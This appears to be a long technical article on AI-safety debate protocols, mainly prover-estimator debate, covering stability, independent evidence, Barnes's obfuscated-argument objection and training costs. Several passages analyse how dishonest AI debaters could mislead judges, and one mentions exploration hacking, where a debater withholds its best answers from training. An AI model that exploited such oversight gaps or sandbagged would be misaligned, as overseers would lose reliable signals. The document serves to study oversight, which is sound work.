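The arrangements in the second and last rows use the same number of subclaims but differ greatly under the 2025 definition. Voting on each link corrects errors before they accumulate. If Alice takes the vote only after each chain has reached its conclusion, each chain is already wrong 65 per cent of the time, and the majority is wrong even more often, which is why the 2025 construction includes a vote at every layer. Under the 2026 definition, the two arrangements are equally fragile.

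If one intact support or chain is enough for a "yes", an honest "no" is harder to defend, though the table doesn't show this. When all nine chains are broken, Bob can deny it by claiming that one chain, chosen at random, is intact. The constant for the honest answer is then 9, compared with 1 for a single broken chain.

With ten chains of ten links, the constant ρ is 10 whatever the true answers are. It is at least 10 because there are always ten non-overlapping overturning sets. It can't exceed 10 because ten answers always settle the conclusion, either by showing one intact chain or by showing one broken link in each chain. Kothari, Kovacs-Deak and colleagues (2026), in *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree*, use this arrangement as an example of a rule with many non-overlapping overturning sets for every list of answers. Kulkarni and Tal use the same arrangement to show that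 their square-root limit is the best possible, since 10 is the square root of the 100 subclaims.

Copying evidence can still be worthwhile because votes protect an argument against mistakes in the evidence. If one support out of 90 is false, a chain with nine supports per link still reaches the right conclusion, and its constant rises only from 18 to 18.2. A chain with one support per link fails if one of its supports is false. Under the 2026 rules, however, votes don't protect the honest prover against an estimator who invents doubts.

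### What does lower ρ

The constant falls if the conclusion can survive the failure of some of its links. Suppose all *q* subclaims are true and any *t* of them are enough. To overturn the conclusion, Bob has to reverse *q* − *t* + 1 answers. He does best to spread these evenly over all *q* subclaims, so

ρ = *q*/(*q* − *t* + 1).

If all ten subclaims must hold, the constant ρ is 10. If the argument still holds when any one of them fails, ρ is 5, because Bob now needs two errors for every lie. By contrast, ρ stays at 10 with ninety subclaims arranged in nine complete chains.

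The table gives the constant for ten subclaims with different thresholds. The last column is for the case where the conclusion is false because the number of true subclaims is one short of the threshold.

| Subclaims needed | ρ if all ten are true | ρ if the conclusion just fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 3 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 |

The two constants in each row multiply to ten, so a threshold that makes "yes" easier to defend makes a narrow "no" harder. Kulkarni and Tal's proof of the square-root limit uses a similar trade-off. Let *s* be the largest number of answers, in any one list, that could each reverse the conclusion alone. They show that some list has a constant of at least *s* and some list has a constant of at least *q*/*s*. Since *s* and *q*/*s* multiply to *q*, they can't both be below the square root of *q*.

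The benefit depends on how many subclaims are true. If *T* subclaims are true and the rule requires *t*, the constant ρ is *T*/(*T* − *t* + 1). If an argument has ten subclaims, requires seven to be true, and has exactly seven true ones, then ρ = 7, even though the rule allows three to fail.

Spare support makes a large difference over several rounds. If seven true subclaims out of ten are enough at each of three splits, errors grow by a factor of at most 2.5<sup>3</sup>, or about 16, instead of 1,000. The honest prover's minimum is 1/2.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.026, instead of 0.0001. A false conclusion needs at least four false subclaims among the ten that Alice calls true, so a random descent through three splits finds an error at least 6.4 per cent of the time.

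But every split needs this spare support, because the protocol uses one value of ρ for the whole debate, and it must be large enough for the most fragile split. If two of the three splits need only seven subclaims but the third needs all ten, ρ must be 10, and the guaranteed minimum is back at 0.0001.

Alice can't create spare support by lowering the threshold, because the agreed rule has to give the right answer. If a proof has ten necessary steps, a rule that requires only nine correct steps will accept invalid proofs. She has to find a different argument whose conclusion would still hold if one step were wrong.

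Algebra offers a general way to rewrite an argument so that it has this property, though it has a drawback. If ten numbers settle a claim, Alice can treat them as the values of a polynomial of degree at most 9 at ten points, then calculate its values at 100 points. Two different such polynomials agree at no more than nine points, so if Alice lied about even one of the original numbers, at least 91 of the 100 values would have to be false, and a random check would almost always find one.

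But the honest prover, Alice, has to be able to calculate those values. Each new value can depend on all ten original numbers, and if she rewrites every level of the tree this way, a single value near the top can depend on every question at the bottom. She may be unable to calculate such a value even if she knows the answer to each subclaim in her original argument. The rewritten argument would then have plenty of redundancy but would no longer be A-provable, so the completeness guarantee would not apply.

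## Can anyone tell whether the lines of support are independent?

Suppose a shop promises a discount on orders of 100 items or more, but the specification for its billing program says "more than 100". A programmer writes the program from that specification, and a tester uses the same specification to write nine tests, all with orders of exactly 100 items. The program passes all nine tests but overcharges every customer who orders 100 items.

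Alice now argues that the program bills these customers correctly because most of the nine tests pass. The tests did pass, so Bob can't gain by doubting them, and the judge will confirm any that Alice picks. Her argument is also fairly stable, with ρ = 1.8. She tells the truth about every test, wins the debate and leaves the judge with a false belief about the program.

### Why independence matters for safety

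The 2025 version has this weakness when it uses majority votes to make an argument stable, because it replaces the original question with one about the votes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a random seed to select one fallible judge from all possible judges, and the new question is how the votes come out with that judge's answers. The two questions have the same answer for all but a tiny share of seeds if the evidence is independent enough, but their answers can differ for many seeds if the pieces of evidence share an error.

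The soundness theorem covers only the question about the votes, so an honest prover can win with a false answer to the original question when the votes rest on dependent evidence. Independence therefore matters for safety as well as usefulness.

No step in the protocol checks whether the lines of support are independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that asking the judge questions can't verify this either. Independence depends on how often a fallible judge's answers differ from an ideal judge's, and on whether they tend to differ together. Each question yields only the fallible judge's answer, and nobody can consult the ideal judge for comparison.

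Even a small chance of a shared error limits how reliable a majority vote can be. Suppose the specification is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and when it is right, each test misleads independently 10 per cent of the time. A majority of nine tests then misleads about 1.1 per cent of the time, and a majority of 47 about 1 per cent. Ignoring the specification error would give estimates of less than 0.1 per cent for nine tests and almost zero for 47.

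Alice can remove this weakness by adding a subclaim that the specification matches the shop's promise, which the judge can check by comparing two documents. Alice's conclusion now needs that subclaim as well as a majority of the tests, so ρ rises from 1.8 to 2.8, and her guaranteed minimum in a one-round debate falls from 0.31 to 0.13. But this fix only works if someone suspects the specification.

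### Programs written separately

Another precaution is to have people produce the evidence separately. Engineers tried this with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program and the system uses the majority result. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 and was mostly limited to safety-critical work because of its cost. Language models have made code much cheaper, and people have started experimenting with many versions again.

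Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all used the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

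Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

The published counts also show how well voting would have worked. On average, a single program failed in about 700 of the million cases. In a randomly chosen team of three, at least two would have failed together in about 37 cases, compared with about one if their failures had been independent. Voting would therefore have greatly reduced failures, but an engineer who assumed independence would have greatly underestimated how many remained. A vote among all 27 programs would have been right in every case, since no more than eight failed at once.

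Unlike in the billing example, the specification doesn't seem to have caused the shared faults. Knight and Leveson had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities, and they thought none of the shared faults came from it. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which can fail when a computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults in the preliminary analysis all appeared at both universities.

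The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Most of the students had little professional experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the shared mistakes. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the result, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the work. The experiment does show that keeping people apart isn't enough to make their errors independent, because they can find the same parts of a problem difficult.

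### Language models that make the same mistakes

Alice might also collect evidence from several language models, but these can share mistakes because they learned from similar data, even if nobody gives them a faulty document. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so models don't count as similar merely because both are usually right. Agreement was substantially higher between models that were individually accurate, and between those with the same developer or underlying design. Some of this agreement may occur because better models choose wrong answers that are nearly right. Still, switching to more accurate models may make their remaining errors less independent.

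Shared errors can make a majority vote less reliable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent. If the models had been independent and each right 80 per cent of the time, a majority would have been right on 99.6 per cent. The best single model scored 90.5 per cent, though someone without the answer key wouldn't have known which model to trust.

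The same problem appears when models give probabilities, as Bob does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors, which would be 0 if the errors were unrelated and 1 if they rose and fell together perfectly, ranged from 0.742 to 0.822 and averaged 0.771. Without the questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data, the average was 0.781.

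With correlations this high, averaging the three forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15 per cent if the models are equally accurate. Averaging three independent forecasts would reduce it by 67 per cent. Averaging more models with the same correlation could never reduce it by more than 23 per cent in total.

The researchers cite typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier work and may not be directly comparable. Some correlation is also unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

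Irving wants Alice and Bob to be similar models so that Alice can't hide what she knows from Bob. But shared training also makes Bob more likely to have the same misconceptions as Alice, including a mistaken belief that two pieces of evidence are unrelated.

### A judge with a consistent bias

One person's habits of judgement can connect otherwise unrelated pieces of evidence, as with Charlie Steiner's gloom-averse judge, mentioned earlier. Bob can't protect himself just by predicting the judge's answers, because those answers may be inconsistent with each other.

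Suppose a struggling firm will either cut jobs or go bankrupt, but not both. The judge accepts this but says no to every gloomy prediction, and so denies both outcomes. Alice claims that the firm will cut jobs, and Bob gives this a probability of 0.5. Alice now has two ways to win:

- She can call 0.5 too low and offer the subclaim that the firm will go bankrupt. The judge says no, which implies that it will cut jobs.
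- She can call 0.5 too high and ask about the job cuts directly. The judge says no to that as well.

If the debate has one round and ρ is 2, Alice can earn at least 0.375 on average, no matter what probabilities Bob gives or what the firm does. An honest prover with a stable argument is guaranteed only 0.25. The soundness theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the judge's answers determine a single correct answer to each claim.

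In a reply to Steiner under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving separates errors in the judge's answers from errors that debate introduces. The firm example involves the first kind. Even if people answered every question at the bottom of the tree, without any debate, the full calculation would give yes by one route and no by the other.

He was particularly concerned about AI systems that do safety research. Many organisations plan to supervise such systems with methods like debate, and people like to be optimistic that new safety schemes will work. If nine reviewers all share that optimism, their approvals may provide little more evidence than one.

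Irving had already proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), which he wrote at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The remedy assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a share ε of some population of questions, without saying which ones. Bob may change the judge's answers to any group of questions up to that share. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument survives every such change.

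This rule allows for shared errors without anyone having to measure them. Suppose ε is 1 per cent, and Alice needs a majority of nine judgements. If all nine concern one topic that makes up 0.3 per cent of the questions, Bob can change every answer. If they concern nine separate topics of that size, he can change only three answers, and she keeps her majority. Alice therefore has an incentive to use evidence that depends on different kinds of judgement.

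It is hard to decide which population of questions to use when estimating the judge's error rate. A judge who is right about 99.5 per cent of ordinary questions could still be wrong about every question of one rare kind, and trained debaters might steer almost every debate towards that kind. Irving notes that one can observe which questions debates produce, but the judge's error rate on them remains an assumption.

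The rule may also be too strict. A commenter gave the example of a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops running. Only a tiny share of all questions about programs would be relevant, so Bob might be able to change every relevant answer.

Another practical problem is that Bob's choice of questions could be too large to write down. Irving suggested using a saved copy of Bob to decide which answers to reject, and sampling questions to check that the copy doesn't reject too many. The copy would have to compute many of its decisions in advance, and he wasn't sure how to avoid that.

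A reader also asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. One suggestion in reply was to give some questions to teams with more expertise and time, and compare their answers with the judge's. Another was to raise ε until debate stops being useful, then lower it slightly. This second approach would show how much error debate can tolerate, but not how often the judge is wrong.

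### Could the debaters argue about independence?

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that the debaters might hold a further debate about how the evidence is related, but whether a judge could follow it is an open question. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask, for example, whether a person given three pieces of evidence could accurately tell whether they are independent. For some questions, it isn't clear what independent evidence would look like. Jacob Pfau, another commenter on their post, mentioned judgements about what makes a mathematical proof natural or clear.

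A debate could work well when Bob can name a shared cause. In the billing example, he could say that all nine tests came from one document, and the judge could check this. Alice's side is harder to defend because independence requires that no important shared cause exists. If she lists 20 possible causes and claims that all are absent, one mistake overturns her conclusion. Her argument has ρ = 20, so in a one-round debate she is guaranteed only 1/400. An argument for independence can therefore be more fragile than the argument it was meant to support. The debaters might also know that some shared cause is likely without being able to find it.

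The judge would need to know which people, documents, instruments and models produced each piece of evidence. Separate origins don't guarantee independence, though. Knight and Leveson's students worked separately, in two different places, and still made the same mistakes. The judge would also need a record, from questions with known answers, of how often such pieces of evidence were wrong on the same question.

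This record would have to be enormous to test the strict condition in the 2025 construction. In the earlier example of a 1,000-bit problem, each piece of evidence was allowed to be wrong at most once in 40,000 times, even when other pieces were wrong. Testing this for just two pieces requires cases where the first is wrong, which occur at most once in 40,000 questions. If the second piece is never wrong in about 120,000 such cases, we can be 95 per cent confident that the condition holds. Finding that many cases would take about five billion questions with known answers.

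In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly argue that experiments can't establish independence at the extremely low failure rates required of software that lives depend on. They also argue that the other arguments for independence aren't strong enough to justify assuming it.

A condition weaker than independence is easier to test. Many pieces of evidence can together be enough if each is right two thirds of the time, even when others are wrong. Knight and Leveson's programs met this standard on average. When one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same case less than 2 per cent of the time. But some pairs fell far short of the standard. One program failed on 323 cases, and another failed on all of them. The judge would therefore need a record of how often each pair failed together. To justify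 a vote among many programs, the condition would also have to hold when several had already failed.

Past results are less informative if Alice learns to choose evidence whose flaws the judge will miss. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which Irving co-wrote, warns that training can concentrate an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It also warns that people could combine correct pieces of research into an overconfident judgement that a system is safe. The blog version, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, adds that debate may not work for such research because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

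A judge who can't establish independence can still use the earlier limit for grouped errors, which is that a majority of nine pieces, each wrong 10 per cent of the time, is wrong at most 18 per cent of the time. To bring that limit down to 1 per cent, each piece must be wrong no more than about 0.56 per cent of the time, and relying on any one of them would then give a better guarantee than the vote.

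## Which true arguments does the requirement shut out?

Some true claims have only one known justification, which fails if any step in it is wrong. The estimator, Bob, can deny such a claim while being only slightly wrong about each step, so an honest prover can't secure her usual minimum reward. Her reward is then too small to distinguish her from a dishonest prover, so the people training her learn nothing from the debate, although the false answer doesn't win either.

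In the 2026 version, the designers control how much the requirement shuts out by choosing ρ. A higher ρ excludes fewer arguments but lowers the minimum reward for all of them. For example, with ρ = 5 and three rounds, the honest minimum reward is 1/625.

### Four arguments near the boundary

A mathematical proof with 1,000 necessary steps is over this limit. With three rounds, Alice has to split it ten ways each time, and every part must hold, so ρ is 10. A second proof of the same theorem would reassure most mathematicians, but it doesn't lower ρ, because Bob can say that each proof has one bad step somewhere.

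The requirement can admit or shut out a security argument, depending on how the system is built. Suppose a company claims that outsiders can't read its customer records, and there are 40 routes into the system. All 40 must be closed, so ρ is 40. If the engineers send all traffic through one gateway, the claim needs only two subclaims, that nothing bypasses the gateway and that the gateway works, so ρ is 2. An argument that depends on one critical component is therefore easier to defend than one that depends on many. But if the gateway works only when all 40 of its filtering rules are right, ρ is 40 again at the next split. Putting a second gateway behind the first makes the records safer but leaves ρ at 40, for the same reason that a second proof doesn't help.

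It is much easier to argue that the system is insecure. One open route is enough to let outsiders in, so if Alice knows where it is, she has an argument with ρ = 1.

In the earlier drug-trial example, where two thirds of the trials favour the drug, ρ is 4. A careful reviewer would add the subclaim that no large group of failed trials has gone unpublished. This must also be true, so ρ rises to 5, just within the limit. If only seven of twelve trials favoured the drug, ρ would be 8.

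The stability requirement also applies to the argument for each trial in a literature review. A trial might count only if the researchers assigned patients at random, followed nearly all of them and reported the outcome they had planned to report. These three necessary conditions are within the limit. But if one trial also depends on a long computer analysis with no room for error, Alice loses her guarantee even if the debate never reaches that trial, because the theorem requires every split in her tree to be stable.

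The last example is a theft trial. Five witnesses say they saw the defendant leave a gallery with a painting, and if even one of them is right, he left with it. When all five are right, Bob can deny this only by calling all five wrong, so ρ is 1. The prosecution must also show that the painting belonged to someone else and that the defendant meant to keep it. With three necessary elements, ρ is 3, which is still acceptable. A circumstantial case can be more fragile. If it needs every one of eight separate facts about keys, cameras and phone records, ρ is 8.

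The value of ρ depends only on which errors would overturn the conclusion, not on how certain each step is. A proof whose steps are all beyond doubt therefore has the same ρ as one whose steps are true but hard to believe.

### One stable argument is enough

Alice chooses how to split her claim, so she can still defend a claim that has a fragile argument if it also has a stable one. Suppose she says that a charity received two million pounds last year. She could go through 30,000 receipts, but that argument is fragile because every receipt must be right. She can instead point out that the charity's books, its bank statements and an auditor's separate count all show the same figure. This argument is stable because the total is right if any one of the three is accurate.

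The requirement therefore excludes a true claim only if Alice has no stable argument for it. This makes it hard to estimate how many true claims are lost, since finding a fragile argument for a claim doesn't show that the claim is excluded. Thomas Kwa, a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, asked for an example of a claim with no stable argument. Beth Barnes answered with kinds of argument, such as proofs that need every step to be correct, but did not name a claim.

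Elsewhere in the discussion, Barnes mentioned Paul Christiano's example of unsupervised translation. A system might learn to translate a language by reading a lot of text in it, without seeing any translations. It could be right about what a sentence means, but its reasons would be spread over everything it had read, and it might have no compact, stable argument to give a judge. Barnes thought such cases might be fairly rare. She also thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have found more stable arguments if they had relied more on independent evidence.

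Jacob Pfau proposed a way to measure how often stable arguments exist. Debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem, hidden from the judge, and argue about whether it uses some other named theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics wouldn't settle the question. The honest debater would have to argue from what mathematicians find natural, as someone giving research advice does.

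### Barnes's objection

In June 2025, Barnes praised the technical work in the 2025 version but wrote that it should not change anyone's view much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She called the title "a bit misleading" and believed it would change, but the 2026 version kept it.

Her main point was that the protocol doesn't solve the examples she published in 2020, in which the judge had to tell an honest but fragile argument from an obfuscated one. Prover-estimator debate rejects both, because Bob can give the same probabilities in each case. This is safe, but the honest debater still can't win with the fragile argument.

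Barnes and Christiano had described one way out for her. She could try to convince the judge that her opponent would be able to point to a flaw if there were one. They gave three reasons why this might not work:

- It may be false.
- She may not know whether it is true.
- She may know that it is true but be unable to explain why, for example because she relies on an intuition built up over many similar problems.

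Barnes returned to this idea in 2025 when she compared an honest proof that a primality test works with the obfuscated argument about factors. Each argument fails if any of its parts fails. But the debaters understand the mathematics behind the test well enough to judge quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct, while they have no similar understanding of which interval contains a factor.

The stability constant ρ doesn't capture this difference, because it depends on the agreed rule and the right answers, not on what the debaters would have noticed if an answer had been different. If each argument rests on ten subclaims that must all be true, and all ten are true, ρ is 10 for both. Barnes hoped for a protocol that accepts a large, fragile argument when its structure matches the debaters' own understanding. She added that such a protocol still wouldn't reveal everything an AI system knows,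 since the system may know things for which there is no argument people can follow.

How much this matters depends on how many useful claims have only fragile arguments. Barnes and Christiano believed in 2020 that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments small or robust enough to trust. They observed that an expert can often be justified in having 90 per cent confidence in a claim without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Experts rely on concepts that have worked for them before. Explaining those concepts to someone else can make the argument much longer, and its structure may no longer match how the expert thinks.

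### The replies

Irving agreed with Barnes and discussed experiments and datasets that might show how often the problem occurs. In their post, Brown-Cohen and Irving had already credited her 2020 work with discussing the need for stability. They also said that their paper offers one way to achieve stability but does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

Pfau thought the result should still be a significant update for most people who knew about obfuscated arguments. He asked Barnes whether she thought the proof that a suitable estimator exists was too weak to matter in practice, or whether she had known all along that obfuscation threatens only completeness. She confirmed that she had already known this.

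Unlike older recursive debate, the 2026 version gives the opponent a computationally feasible reply to an obfuscated argument. This improves safety, which supports Pfau. But it doesn't help with the physics questions that Barnes and Christiano studied unless someone finds stable arguments for them, which supports Barnes. The exchange took place before anyone reported the error in the 2025 theorem, so the guarantee Pfau was defending holds only in its corrected form.

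### Do errors have to shrink?

In her answer to Kwa, Barnes also objected that the 2025 definition was very strict. As she read it, Bob's error on a claim had to be smaller than his largest error on its subclaims, which rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate. She was right about that consequence, since even a claim with two necessary subclaims fails the definition. Errors of 0.1 on each subclaim can produce an error of 0.19 on the claim, and the limit was 0.05.

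The 2026 definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each split, so it allows short chains of necessary steps. The table shows what an honest prover can secure if she keeps halving such a chain, which gives ρ = 2 at every split.

| Steps that must all be right | Rounds | Honest prover's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1/8 |
| 16 | 4 | 1/32 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1/2,048 |
| About a million | 20 | About 1/2,000,000 |

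The new definition therefore resolves the objection only for small arguments. For large ones, the minimum is one divided by twice the number of steps, and Alice does no better than a random search for a single flaw. A million-step proof now meets the definition, but the reward for it is too small to be useful.

### Stability, compactness and A-provability

Barnes told Kwa that an argument needs both stability and compactness, and that more of one can make up for less of the other. Neither she nor Irving defined compactness formally, but it means roughly that the argument is small. She thinks the important thing is how quickly someone exploring the tree gets evidence about which debater is dishonest.

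The earlier results on random checking show that a stable argument can be much larger than a fragile one and just as easy to check. A tree with ten levels, in which every claim needs a majority of nine subclaims, has about 3.5 billion questions at the bottom. If the top claim is false and Alice defends it to the end, a random descent reaches an error with probability at least (5/9)<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 357. A random check of a list of 357 necessary steps, one of them false, has the same chance of finding the error. The tree is about ten million times larger than the list.

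Irving added a third condition, A-provability. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it, Alice's strategy must answer the main question and every subclaim correctly, and supply the right evidence at the bottom. Without this condition, Irving wrote, one could always use an algebraic trick to create a lot of independent evidence, then turn that evidence into stability.

The trick is a version of the polynomial rewriting described earlier that uses a finite field, a number system with finitely many numbers. In the simplest kind, the numbers are remainders. For division by 7, they are 0 to 6, and 3 × 5 is 1 because 15 leaves a remainder of 1.

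Suppose a claim depends on four yes-or-no questions, labelled (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), with answers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each 1 for yes or 0 for no. Alice forms the polynomial

*F*(*x*, *y*) = *a*(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) + *b*(1 − *x*)*y* + *cx*(1 − *y*) + *dxy*.

*F* gives the four answers at the four labels. But *x* and *y* can now be any of the seven numbers, so *F* has 49 values instead of four. If Alice lies about *d*, the value at (*x*, *y*) changes by *xy*, which is zero only when *x* or *y* is zero, so 36 of the 49 values are wrong, compared with one of the four original answers.

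The effect is much stronger for long lists. Twenty variables can label about a million questions. In a field of 1,009 numbers, a single wrong answer changes about 98 per cent of the values. Alice could have the protocol draw some of these values at random, use them as her subclaims and decide the claim by majority. If all of them were true, ρ would be less than 2, compared with about a million if the claim originally needed every answer to be right.

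As with the earlier polynomial, however, Alice may be unable to calculate the values she is defending, because most of them combine all the original answers. With 200 variables there are 2<sup>200</sup> answers, so even if she could answer any one question instantly, she could never add them all up unless they followed a convenient pattern.

The judge also has a problem, because a person can answer question (1,0) but no question (5,3) exists. To get back to real questions, Alice has to replace one variable at a time with 0 and 1. The value at *x* = 5, for example, follows from the values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, but both must be right, so ρ is 2 at each split. After twenty splits, the argument is fragile again, as it was before the encoding.

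Some famous theorems about interactive proofs do use this kind of encoding. They work because the checker has a formula for the computation and can evaluate it at any point in the field, but nobody has a formula for a person's judgement. A result relativises if it still holds when everyone can consult the same black box, whose answers they can see but whose workings they can't. A human judge is such a black box, so a protocol for supervising AI systems generally needs a proof that relativises. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which studies proofs by a single AI system without an opponent, likewise notes that earlier results don't carry over directly when a computation can consult human judgement or the web. The theorem for prover-estimator debate avoids this difficulty because it uses the judge only as a source of answers.

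A-provability also means only that a good strategy exists, not that training will find it. A debater might hold back its best answer so that training never reinforces it. UK AISI calls this exploration hacking and lists it among the open problems for debate.

### Leaving exact steps to a machine

A proof assistant such as Lean could reduce these losses by checking the exact steps, leaving debate to handle only the uncertain evidence. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. Alice can then replace a proof of any length with the single subclaim that Lean accepts it, which anyone can test by running the program.

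This would let the 1,000-step proof meet the requirement, provided someone can write it in Lean. Alice would need only two subclaims, that Lean accepts the proof and that the formal statement means the same as the theorem, so ρ would be 2. The same approach could also help with the gateway if engineers proved that its 40 rules meet the specification. The debaters would still have to debate whether the specification is right and whether traffic can bypass the gateway.

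Those remaining questions can also be fragile. If a formal statement relies on 30 definitions and all of them must match what people mean, ρ is 30. For example, the 2025 paper's acknowledgements thank Lean for rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof, but the published theorem was false because of how it defined stability. Lean would not have accepted a proof of a faithful formal version of that theorem, so the Lean check can't have covered the theorem exactly as published.

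Machine checking does little for the literature review or the theft trial, which have few exact steps, though these often have stable arguments anyway. The requirement still shuts out long arguments that can't be put into formal language and in which a mistake at any step could undermine the conclusion. The physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano collected were largely of this kind. The division of labour therefore reduces the number of true arguments shut out, but it doesn't answer Barnes's objection.

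### Has anyone shown that stability is necessary?

Nobody has proved that every useful debate protocol needs stability, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the question open in the 2026 version. Their own protocol does require something close to it. If every split in Alice's tree magnifies errors by a factor *f*, Bob can deny her true claim, stay consistent and limit her to 1/*f*<sup>*d*</sup> in a debate of *d* rounds. With ρ = 2 and three rounds, this is less than her promised 1/16 whenever *f* is above about 2.5. In longer debates, the cut-off moves closer to 2. The later protocol by Li and colleagues works quite differently but covers the same stable problems, which suggests that the limit isn't due only to the scoring rules.

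Other forms of debate don't have this requirement. Doubly-efficient debate can accept a proof in which every step is necessary, as long as the judge's answers are consistent and Alice writes out the whole proof. The original recursive debate can also accept such a proof if the debaters have unlimited computing power. It is still an open question whether debaters with limited computing power can defend such a proof without writing it all out.

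Debaters can't help a judge check a fragile argument if they know nothing about where a flaw might be. Suppose a claim needs 1,000 true subclaims, and either all are true or exactly one, chosen at random, is false. A judge who checks ten of them will find the false one, if there is one, only 1 per cent of the time, and debaters who know no more than the judge can't improve on that. In Barnes's primality example, the debaters know more than the judge because they would recognise a false lemma if they saw one. A protocol that used this knowledge might accept some fragile arguments safely, but it would need a way to show the judge that the debaters have it.

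## What would training under this rule cost, and what has been tested?

Training discourages lying only if some debates penalise it. Ordinary recursive debate with random picks finds a single hidden flaw only about once in *q*<sup>*d*</sup> debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that prover-estimator debate needs about ρ<sup>*d*</sup> debates to give a useful training signal.

### How many debates it takes

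Suppose Alice splits each claim into eight subclaims for five rounds, giving 32,768 questions at the bottom of the tree. The table shows how the number of debates depends on how many of the eight subclaims her conclusion needs, assuming she says all eight are true. The last column applies to the later protocol by Li and colleagues, in which each debate catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

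| Subclaims needed | ρ | ρ<sup>5</sup> | Debates for a 95% chance of catching a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any five | 2 | 32 | 95 |
| Any seven | 4 | 1,024 | About 3,100 |
| All eight | 8 | 32,768 | About 98,000 |

In the last row, the advantage over ordinary recursive debate is gone.

These counts are probably too low for prover-estimator debate. In Li and colleagues' protocol, an honest prover never loses, so a single loss exposes a wrong answer. In prover-estimator debate, any prover can gain or lose in a single debate, and only average rewards distinguish honest provers from dishonest ones. With ρ = 2 and five rounds, the honest minimum is 1/64. In the earlier example of ten subclaims with one hidden flaw, a lying prover's reward had a standard deviation of 0.3, about twenty times as much. Measuring her average reward to within half the honest minimum, with 95 per cent confidence,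 would take about 5,700 debates. With ρ = 4, it would take about 23 million. Training doesn't require this precision at every step, but it relies on the same noisy rewards.

If human judgement is a black box, a cleverer protocol can't manage with far fewer than ρ<sup>*d*</sup> answers from it. Li and colleagues prove this even for a judge with every advantage, including an honest Bob's help and a view of the whole tree. If every split has a stability constant of at least ρ and the questions at the bottom are all different, being right with probability 1 − ε takes at least (1 − 2ε)ρ<sup>*d*</sup> answers. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, being right 90 per cent of the time takes at least 820 answers.

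The proof uses the answers that the judge and Bob are least likely to check. Suppose they check *m* answers. At each split, some overturning set receives at most 1/ρ of their attention. Following such sets down the tree leads to a group of bottom questions that they reach with probability at most *m*/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. Reversing all the answers in that group reverses the conclusion, and the judge and Bob can't notice unless they check one of those answers.

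This limit counts Bob's predictions of human answers as well as the answers people give. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one human answer, but the debaters still have to work through an argument of about *q*<sup>*d*</sup> steps.

A debate can therefore take little of people's time even when it takes a lot of computation. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that for a question a million bits long, the judge needs to read only around 20 bits. The judge can't read fewer if every bit of the question matters, because 20 successive choices of where to look can reach only about a million places. Choosing at random saves at most three bits. The figure of 20 is optimistic, since their proof gives log<sub>2</sub>(*m*) + 3 bits when checking the debate takes a circuit of *m* gates. If *m* is the cube of the question's length, that comes to about 63. The paper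 also leaves open whether the result holds for debaters with limited computing power.

### How large the estimator has to be

The soundness proof builds Bob's circuit from a list of corrections, and its size is of the order of *q* 2<sup>3*q*</sup> *n* *d*<sup>2</sup>/η<sup>2</sup>. The factors come from different parts of the construction:

- Bob needs about 2<sup>*q*</sup>/δ<sup>2</sup> corrections, where δ is the error he can tolerate on each test.
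- Each correction adjusts the probabilities of all 2<sup>*q*</sup> patterns of answers.
- Each adjustment runs a test of size about *nq*, which can consult Alice's strategy.
- The proof adds another 2<sup>*q*</sup> for stating the whole distribution. A more careful proof may be able to remove this factor, since each correction already works on the whole distribution.
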